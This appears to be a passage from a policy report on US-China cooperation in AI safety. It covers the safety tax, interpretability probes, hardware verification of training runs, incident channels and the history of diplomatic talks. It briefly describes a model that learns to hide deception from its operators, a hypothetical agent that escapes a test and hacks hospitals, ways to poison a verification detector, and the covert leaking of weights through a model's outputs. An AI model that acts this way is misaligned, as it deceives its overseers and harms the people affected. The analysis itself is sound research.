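| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations do not show how safety research affects a model. For example, more capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but that doesn't mean that research on truthfulness makes models more capable.

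The correlations are more useful for predicting which safety improvements a rival will make without help. A Chinese company that builds a more capable model will probably also raise its TruthfulQA score, so there is little point in withholding American research that only raises that score. The more capable models in the study flattered users more, so a rival is less likely to reduce flattery just by making its models more capable.

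Experiments that test the same model before and after safety training come closer to measuring spillover. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is its weights before safety training and θ is its weights afterwards. A positive Δ would be a spillover. Researchers often find a negative one, which they call a *safety tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The better the set made the model's safety, the more general ability the model lost.

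*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports what happened to two small models when researchers raised the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 on the paper's scale:

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (American) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 59.8 → 60.0 | 54.3 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Chinese) | 82.2 → 65.5 | 71.4 → 69.3 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost 17 points. Both models improved on TruthfulQA as their mathematics got worse. Ren and colleagues had found that TruthfulQA scores closely follow general ability, so an official who relied on that correlation would have expected the scores to fall.

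The safety tax is consistent with OpenAI's result, since people can prefer a model's answers even if the model has become worse at mathematics. But it means that some safety methods would not make a rival's models more capable.

Methods that reduce the safety tax are a harder case. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes that models lose ability because the safety examples they are trained on were written by another model or a person, in a style unlike their own reasoning. Rewriting the examples to suit the model raised its average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary safety training on one dataset and by 21.2% on another, without making it less safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding examples of well-behaved AI to the text a model first learns from, which has only a marginal effect on general ability.

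If a published method reduced the performance lost to safety training, a Chinese company that already does such training would get more capable models. A Chinese company that skips it to preserve performance would have less reason to do so. American officials might reasonably want to help the second company but not the first, but publishing the method would make it available to both.

### Interpretability as a training tool

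In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used interpretability to make Google's Gemma 3 12B invent fewer facts. They used *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate, for instance, how likely a claim the model has just written is to be false. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked Gemma's claims by searching the web, and the researchers trained probes to predict the results of these checks. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes reward good withdrawals and corrections, and Gemma learns from the rewards.

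The finished system was 58% less likely to invent facts. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from Gemma itself becoming more accurate, 13 from fixing the flagged claims, and 35 from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made its later claims more reliable. Gemma's results on standard tests stayed about the same.

Interpretability made the product better but did not improve the model's general ability. The cost may be the more sensitive result, because the probes were about 90 times cheaper to run than checking with Gemini. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire AI suggest using probes to train models on other tasks whose results are expensive to check. If that works, a rival could use the technique for much more than accuracy.

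Other interpretability research has struggled to show that it is useful at all. Tegmark and colleagues' list of unsolved problems included finding techniques that work on large models and outperform methods that look only at inputs and outputs. A year later, the *Consensus* still described it as uncertain how often interpretability techniques did both. Withholding a technique gives no protection if a simpler method works better.

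### The danger of an unsafe rival

Even a method with a large spillover may be worth sharing if it prevents a disaster, since a Chinese system that escaped human control could harm Americans too. The benefit to Americans depends on what Chinese developers would do without help. If a Chinese laboratory had a powerful model that sometimes deceived its operators, a cautious laboratory would not use it until the problem was solved, so an American alignment method would speed up Chinese AI without preventing an accident. The same method would make everyone safer if the laboratory were reckless enough to use the model anyway, and it would speed up Chinese AI much less. Sharing is therefore most valuable with reckless laboratories, which officials are least inclined to trust. Most laboratories are probably somewhere in between, and even a careful one may think it has stopped a model from deceiving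 its operators when the model has only learned to hide the deception.

A well-aligned model may also obey bad instructions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats it as an open empirical question whether alignment research makes catastrophic misuse more likely. It recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving operators fine control over a model's behaviour. It also recommends that alignment researchers assess in their papers how malicious people could use their techniques. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, but it opposes stopping the research, because poorly aligned models already harm people and could do much more harm as they act with less supervision.

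Some of the safe-by-design research that the IDAIS scientists favour may avoid much of this problem. In one approach that Tegmark and colleagues describe, engineers extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they can prove correct. The resulting system is less capable, because much of what a model can do, such as recognising faces, is too hard to write in that form. Americans could share this approach with little worry because it would make a rival's systems safer but weaker. The rival might reject it because it weakens them. Such methods also cannot yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave.

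### What nuclear locks show

Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety technology, *Keep your enemies safer*, examines a similar choice. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

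An early device worked much like a combination lock, so an American could describe the idea without describing the bomb. Later versions were much more closely integrated with the weapon, so explaining how to build one also meant explaining part of the weapon. For this reason, Ding found, sharing complex technology takes more trust.

Such trust is hard to keep. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China and the United States began to cooperate on science in the early 1970s and on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon afterwards. China was eager to learn from the far more advanced United States, which was eager to resume contact. In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. But NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that rivalry has since derailed official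 cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

Alignment methods also range from simple to complex. The advice to rewrite safety examples in a model's own style fits in a sentence. A company's full procedure for aligning its best model includes its data, its reward models and its staff's experience, which are all also part of how it builds the model. An American engineer who taught Chinese colleagues the whole procedure would teach them a good deal about making a powerful model, just as explaining a later nuclear lock would reveal part of the weapon's design.

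Alignment methods also differ from locks on nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the comparison. Training on people's ratings, an alignment method, made language models much more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A technician can test a lock by entering the wrong code, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a model is aligned, so a rival could rely on a shared method that had not worked. Governments also controlled most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons, while companies and universities do most AI research and publish a lot of it.

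### How much withholding can achieve

Anyone can read *Features as Rewards*, and Gemma is an open-weight model, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could repeat the experiment without permission or help from anyone in America. Open weights are especially useful for interpretability because outsiders cannot examine the internal activity of a model they can use only through a website.

Keeping safety methods secret has also not stopped Chinese companies from building powerful models. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute found one Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, about four months behind in hacking. American companies' real lead is larger because they also have stronger unreleased models. But withholding a safety method that would also advance a rival's capabilities by a few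 months delays the rival by about that long, while its current models stay less safe than they could be.

These gaps measure ability, so they do not show whether Chinese models are nearly as well aligned as American ones. If the Chinese models are not, the case for sharing is stronger, because the dangerous abilities have already spread. Better alignment would do more to prevent accidents with open-weight models than to prevent misuse. Tegmark and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material can often undo a model's protections.

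Companies can still withhold what they haven't published, such as the details of how they train their best models. They might be able to show that a secret method works without revealing it. Researchers already build *model organisms*, models with a deliberate hidden fault, to test whether safety methods can find it. If Chinese researchers built one and an American company's tools found the fault, the researchers would learn that such tools are possible and worth developing, but they would still have to develop their own before their models became safer.

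## Disagreement over verification, chips and model security

A company that wants to show a rival that its safety method works, without handing the method over, needs some form of verification. In Venice, the IDAIS scientists called for joint research on such checks, and Bucknall and colleagues ranked verification among the easier areas for rivals to share. But the tools have to go into data centres or onto AI chips, and governments guard both closely, so the dispute is mainly about whether rivals can safely develop the tools together.

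### Two meanings of the word

Some of the apparent agreement on verification comes from using the same word for different things. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, verification means giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification. The glossary defines it with the question "did I build the system right?", and the section on verification covers red-teaming, mathematical proof and interpretability. Bucknall and colleagues also include mathematical proof, but they mainly mean checking other people's claims about a model, a data centre or compliance with an agreement.

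Suppose a Chinese company claims that its model will never explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and that it trained the model with less computing power than a treaty allows. Testers would check the claim about the virus by trying to trick the model into explaining, which is verification in the Singapore sense. To check the claim about computing power, an inspector needs evidence from the data centre, because the claim concerns what the company did and questioning the model can't settle it.

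The *Consensus* recommends cooperation on "verification mechanisms", and its section on verification includes automated ways of attacking models. The Oxford group would probably class these as evaluations, one of its harder areas. The two documents agree more clearly on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which the *Consensus* covers under "control". Dong's proposal includes both kinds of verification, with mathematical proofs that code written by a model does what it should and records of what the model did.

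### Proving the size of a training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from RAND, describe several ways to check a state's claims about AI. One of them combines repeated calculations with power meters. As an invented example, suppose the United States and China agree that any training run above 2 × 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) needs outside safety tests. A Chinese company says that its run stayed below the limit. It used 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and worked at 40% of that speed on average:

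10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The Americans could check this without seeing the model:

1. China declares where its large computing clusters are and how many chips each one has. The company keeps its code, its training data and copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training.
2. The two countries set up a small *trusted cluster*. The Americans supply and operate the computers, while Chinese guards control the building, supervise the operators and restrict what leaves, perhaps to the single word "pass" or "fail".
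3. The company loads its records into the trusted cluster, which repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training. It might start from the weights saved on day 12, train on the declared data for a while, and check that it arrives at roughly the next saved weights.
4. Sensors in the main data centre measure how much power the chips draw. The Americans compare this with what the declared run should have needed, to see whether the chips were also doing something else.
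5. Inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction, to make sure that China has not assembled a secret cluster.

China has to disclose the locations of its data centres and let foreign-designed equipment into them. Baker and colleagues think revealing the locations is tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The United States has to show China the designs of the sensors and probably the programs that run on the trusted cluster, because no company would give secret software access to its model. However, a company that can read these programs can prepare for the tests they run.

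| Weak point | How someone could cheat | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run | The company exaggerates how long the run took and uses the spare time for a secret one | Estimate how fast the run should have gone, and compare the power used |
| Saved weights | The company fakes weights that pass the check, without having done the training | Further tests for faked data and code, which researchers have not perfected |
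| Sensors | The company tampers with them, or the Americans build in a way to spy | Vetted designs, sealed cases and random inspections |
| Trusted cluster | The Americans smuggle out the weights | Chinese control of the building and of all outgoing data |
| Undeclared clusters | The company trains the model somewhere else | Tracing chips, whistleblowers and spies |

A slow run is hard to interpret. If the company's chips had worked at only 25% of full speed, the same run would have taken 48 days. The reason might have been inefficient software. But if the chips had really run at 40%, the extra 18 days would have been enough for a secret run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. To tell which had happened, the Americans would have to know how fast the company's software could run on its chips, and the company would want to protect that information.

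Special chips might remove some of these steps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could confirm that a run met agreed limits without revealing the run's exact size. The Americans would then have to trust the hardware.

### What researchers have built

The most recent experiment tests part of the power-meter idea. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip was permitted to run a small language model for users or sit idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of these permitted uses, with no examples of model training, and it flagged anything that looked different.

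The detector caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson alternated hidden training with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, so inspectors would still have to find out what, as nuclear inspectors do when they notice an anomaly.

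Earlier detectors were trained on examples of AI training, and evasion methods absent from those examples could fool them. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), was 97% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of model, according to Kimpson. It caught only 48–88% of the training hidden by one disguise, but a second test raised that to at least 98%. Kimpson did not try that disguise.

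Kimpson's most worrying result is that an operator, who controls the chip while the inspector records permitted work, could weaken the detector by secretly training a model during the recording. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half in all) to the 340 windows that set the alarm level made the detector miss the best-hidden run completely. The detector raised no extra false alarms and still caught ordinary training, so an inspector would have thought it was working, even after a simple test. Inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a reference warhead have a similar difficulty, because they first need to know that the reference is genuine.

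Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would turn all the traffic into *hashes*, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal it. Only the hashes would go to the inspector. The inspector could later pick some at random and ask the company to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility. If a fraction p of the records are false, k random checks will find at least one of them with probability

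1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would expose the company 96% of the time, however much traffic there was.

The main gap in this design is that a chatbot's answers can carry hidden messages. Small variations in how chips calculate make it impossible to reproduce every answer exactly, so a company could encode secret data by choosing among the acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring the company to log its exact settings could shrink the leak towards zero, because many systems already give identical answers when the hardware, the software and the number of requests handled together all match. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the device in software but have not built it. They expect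 a demonstration to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months.

None of these methods is ready for use in a treaty. Kimpson used one chip, whereas Baker and colleagues want to monitor thousands at a time and think precise checks might need millions of sensors, one on every data-centre chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that methods for proving how a company trained a model, including the special chips, still need research and development. It found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could start. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could begin soonest because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

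### How much partners would learn

Bucknall and colleagues argue that trust probably requires verifying every layer of the technology, and that it helps if rivals cooperate starting from the lowest layer possible. The lowest layer is the chip, so the case for cooperation is strongest there, but the risk is also greatest because a chip's design is among the most sensitive things a partner could see.

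The risk varies a good deal between tools. The maker of a clamp that fits around a power cable doesn't need to know how the chip is designed, and Kimpson has published the recordings and the code, so Chinese engineers could improve the method without being invited to collaborate. The technique might still help spies, because a government that can tell from a cable what a chip is doing could try this on chips it has no permission to monitor.

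Security features inside the chip are much harder to share. Both sides would have to examine the design closely, and each might keep quiet about a flaw it hoped to exploit. Such features have also failed before. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. The Oxford group proposes open development with rewards for finding flaws as a remedy for backdoors, but this may not be enough for chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check how chips are designed and made, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

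Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by designing a device with no processor that both sides must trust. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the company can confirm that only hashes leave. Where the device needs random numbers, each side supplies some and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result. Rivals could agree on this design and then build their own parts separately, which is much closer to coordination than to collaboration. For now, this approach looks like a safer starting point than a jointly designed chip.

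### Standards for protecting weights

Neither government wants criminals to steal a powerful model, so both have a good reason to share security methods that work. But each also regards the other as a likely thief, and advice that keeps criminals out can also show the other government's spies what defenses to expect.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between common standards and a company's own defences. A standard might require companies to encrypt stored weights and have two people approve any copy. The defences include details such as who those two people are, where the computers are and how long guards take to answer an alarm. They cite the precedent of international standards for cryptographic equipment, which countries wrote together while keeping their own secure systems. For outside checks on a company's security, they cite nuclear inspection.

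Guest and Williams would keep the details of American companies' defences from China, but this position does not really contradict the point above. A stronger American objection is that a standard good enough to stop criminals would also help Chinese laboratories keep out American intelligence. Baker and colleagues list spying as one of the six main ways to verify an AI agreement, so better security in China could make theft less likely but weaken one kind of verification.

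China also has grounds to object to security standards for model weights. Dong complained that American safety terms had become "tools of industrial policy". Dong was not discussing weight security, but the complaint would apply to a standard that only the largest American companies could afford to meet. Chinese companies also have less to gain from securing weights, because they publish those of most of their models. That may change if China's draft export rules stop them from releasing the largest ones.

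Verification can weaken security. A device that reads the traffic between chips is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspector has the key, and Baker and colleagues warn that this may make the data easier to steal. Power sensors and hashes avoid most of that danger because the inspector never receives the data. Negotiators who want both verification and security have reason to prefer these methods, even though they give less complete information.

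### A trial that could settle the question

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and red-teaming. A joint pilot could measure how much an engineer gains by helping to build a verification tool, which is the point in dispute. American and Chinese engineers could build the gateway device in a third country such as Singapore, using old chips and an open-weight model so that no real secrets were at risk. Cankaya and colleagues think one server running a model, one gateway and one server for checking would be enough for a demonstration.

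The organisers would then ask two teams to defeat it. One team would be engineers who had helped build the device, and the other would have only the published design. Each would try to hide a training run from the inspector and to steal a number the organisers had planted in the model's weights. If the builders did no better than the outsiders, joint work would reveal little more than publication already does. If they did much better, governments could still agree on designs but should build the equipment separately.

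The organisers could also secretly ask one engineer on each side to plant a backdoor during construction. If colleagues and people paid to look for flaws regularly found the backdoors, that would support the Oxford group's confidence in open development. Finding them all would be weaker evidence than missing some, because an intelligence agency with a better technique would have strong reason to save it for a real treaty.

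## What has been done in the areas named

American and Chinese researchers have written papers, reviews and glossaries together, but there is no public record of their governments jointly testing a model or building a safety tool. Governments have done that kind of work only with allies. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, which is the closest they have come to carrying out a recommendation from the lists.

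The table grades each area by the closest cooperation on public record in early December 2026:

- *Rivals*: people from American and Chinese institutions have produced something together, officially or unofficially.
- *Allies*: only friendly governments, or companies from one country, have worked together.
- *Declarations*: rivals have made promises but done no known joint work.
- *Nothing found*: there is no public sign of either.

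This section does not count the lists themselves as follow-through. It probably omits some private exchanges, since a government that receives a warning about a rival's model has good reason not to disclose it.

| Area | Grade | Closest cooperation on record |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Rivals | The US and China both worked on the interim *International AI Safety Report* (May 2024) |
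| Safety standards | Rivals | Alibaba, Cisco and Okta wrote a framework for authorising AI agents (by July 2026) |
| Alignment and interpretability | Rivals | Academics in the two countries publish together, as they did before the lists |
| Military AI | Rivals | Experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua published parallel glossaries (August 2024) |
| Evaluations and testing tools | Allies | Government institutes ran three joint exercises (November 2024 to July 2025) |
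| Incident reporting | Allies | Six American companies agreed to share warnings (March 2025); the US–China channel (September 2026) has no known use |
| Model security | Allies | The same six companies agreed to share information about attackers |
| Cyber and biological defence | Allies | Five allied governments warned jointly about AI-assisted hacking (June 2026); nothing similar found on biology |
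| Risk thresholds and red lines | Declarations | American and Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments (from May 2024) |
| Emergency response | Declarations | The US and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (September 2026) |
| Verification | Nothing found | Separate teams have published designs and experiments |

The grade for alignment is the most generous because it relies on the Emerging Technology Observatory's very broad count of joint safety papers. Work in the other three top-graded areas produced documents. Of these, only the scientific assessment involved governments, which nominated experts to advise on it.

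Verification has produced the least joint work, although Bucknall and colleagues rated it as one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Low risk was evidently not enough to get a project started. Evaluations, which they rated as harder, have produced the most joint work, all of it among friendly governments.

### Talks between the American and Chinese governments

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
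|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, without a joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi, Busan, South Korea | AI among the promising areas for cooperation in China's account |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
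| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, United States | First AI discussion within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Reported agreements on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions |

In Geneva, the American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they did not hold a second round before Biden left office eight months later.

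The subject came up again in Beijing in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, as Xiao and colleagues note. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of experts on science and technology relations, called the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced at a briefing that the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi had agreed to a channel by the end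 of that week.

The US and Chinese governments described the result in almost the same words, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", so the Chinese text suggests that they had not settled even the name. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a similar difference over the word "incident" would matter a lot.

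#### Two agendas for November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

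Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a Chinese list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The article, which cites people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, suggests three topics: a common way to classify and grade AI risks, rules for notifying each other of incidents, and a wider framework in which China and other countries have a full say.

The first two topics fit well with Bessent's. Two governments that exchange testing methods will soon need to agree on what counts as a serious result. The third conflicts with American policy. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to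 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by Abiri (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, proposes that the United States and China go beyond Bessent's agenda and next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials can exchange testing practices without changing anything at home, but discussing developers' duties would raise the question of which tests a company must pass.

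It is unclear whether the November round took place, as there is no clear public record of a session separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised. Five days after the meeting, a caption with Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

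The reports from Shenzhen do not make clear how much Trump and Xi agreed on. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence with strong interest but did not go into what it means. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a duty to test models to a promise to keep talking, so the phrase is weak evidence of a new commitment.

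#### What the incident channel lacks

Suppose an AI agent built by a company in Shanghai escapes from a test and begins breaking into hospital computers in Ohio. The company tells Chinese officials, who have to decide whether this is an "incident", whom to call in Washington and how soon, and how much to reveal about the model. American officials then have to decide whether to believe them and what to do.

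The published agreement answers none of these questions. Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天 argues that the countries need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one fails to report.

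The last point is the hardest. A government that gives an early warning admits that one of its companies has lost control of a system, perhaps before it knows how bad the damage is. It will be tempted to wait. The other government might never find out, because attackers often hide an attack's origin. A penalty for silence would therefore apply mainly to incidents that the victim could trace without help.

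Officials could start with the forum that Godek and Elmgren proposed and a shared definition of an incident, which easily passes Bucknall and colleagues' test. Neither would need new research.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The national AI safety institutes have gone furthest in joint technical work. Their governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. It had no single institute to send, and the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared three months later.

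China is therefore outside the network. Its association can receive visitors, hold sessions at conferences and exchange papers, but Chinese testers have not taken part in the three known joint exercises. The United States has become less involved. It hosted the network's launch but did not take part in the second and third exercises. In June 2025 it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network later dropped "safety" from its name too.

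In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the models' weights. Testing without the developer gives a government some of what it would get from a joint exercise, but the developer has no chance to correct mistakes, and even accurate findings look like an attack on a competitor.

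Singapore is the most plausible intermediary, because it belongs to the network and also works with Chinese researchers. A British method for marking an agent's answers could reach Chinese testers through Singapore without the British and Chinese governments meeting. But Singapore could pass on only what its partners were willing to release, so this route suits ordinary testing methods much better than tests for bioweapon skills.

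### Shared assessments of the science

Experts nominated by rival governments have worked together on the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews evidence about the dangers of AI. They could do so partly because the report relies mostly on published research and recommends no policies, so nobody has to reveal secrets or endorse a plan.

The arrangement was still fragile, since by 2026 the United States no longer had a nominee on the panel. Individual Americans can contribute to such a report without their government, so the loss is mainly political. A president who nominated no one can more easily ignore the findings.

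The United Nations has created a larger body for a similar purpose, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel nevertheless has both American and Chinese members.

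The panel gives the UN the role that Chinese officials have asked for, and gives Chinese and American scientists another place to work together. It is less likely to influence American policy, because Kratsios's objection to global governance applies to the UN more than to any other organisation. The American government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly could pass a framework without American support, but independent oversight could do little about the most capable models without that support, because American companies build them.

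### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Two agreements in the autumn of 2026 committed companies to some of the measures on the lists, but neither included both the United States and China.

American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended. Its commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

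These dates make the accord more concrete than most declarations in this field. They also show how a government can address a company's fear of losing customers if it acts alone, since six competitors now face the same deadline. The accord does not commit the companies to share anything with each other, so it is coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' terms. Nobody knows yet whether the auditors will have enough access to find serious problems.

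Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

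Three arrangements for warnings therefore exist side by side, and each leaves out important developers:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Six American companies at the start | Chinese companies; governments |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Companies, except through their governments; all other countries |
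| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | The US and Chinese governments; Google; Meta |

If Google found a flaw that also affected DeepSeek's models, none of these three would let it warn DeepSeek directly. It could ask the US government to pass a warning through the Chinese government, but the United States proposed that channel for incidents that threaten national security, and many useful warnings would concern less serious problems. Google could also publish the flaw, but that would alert criminals at the same time as DeepSeek.

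### Whether the lists caused any of this

Most of these events came after the lists, but there is little evidence that the lists caused them. The incident channel is the best test because it closely resembles what the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice in September 2024. Governments took no visible action on the idea for two years. Bessent then proposed the alert system 61 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' hacking in July 2026. The hacking probably explains the timing of his proposal better than the Venice statement does.

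The incident cannot explain the dialogue as a whole. The presidents had agreed to it in May, and Reuters reported the planned talks on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Asia Times (2026). Some Chinese state media and commentators argued instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference in July. That theory would be hard to test, and it fits poorly with an American agenda that dealt so much with accidents.

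In other cases, existing work influenced the list. The American and British institutes' joint tests, and the joint papers by American and Chinese academics, were under way before Bucknall and colleagues wrote about them. A list that includes work already under way will look successful even if it has no influence.

The UN panel can be traced most clearly to a recommendation. A UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in September 2024, member states endorsed them that month, and the General Assembly created both a year later. Yi Zeng, who had signed the first IDAIS statement, sat on the advisory body. But unlike the independent scientists, that body had a secretary-general who wanted its advice and an assembly that could act on it.

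The lists may still have helped by giving officials something ready to propose. Before describing the November agenda, 玉渊谭天 consulted central participants in the unofficial US–China talks, along with a former OpenAI engineer and the California state senator Jerry McNerney. Chinese commentators close to the government evidently think such people are worth asking. A draft of the alert proposal that borrowed a definition from one of the lists would be stronger evidence, as would an official who remembered where the idea came from, but neither has come to light.

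### Why so little has followed

The best explanation is that no one is responsible for carrying out most of the recommendations. Where joint work did happen, someone had the job of organising it. Britain's and Singapore's institutes ran the joint tests, and Brookings and Tsinghua have kept their dialogue going since 2019. The Venice signatories could not assign the verification research they wanted to anyone, and no government is publicly known to have accepted the IDAIS target for safety spending.

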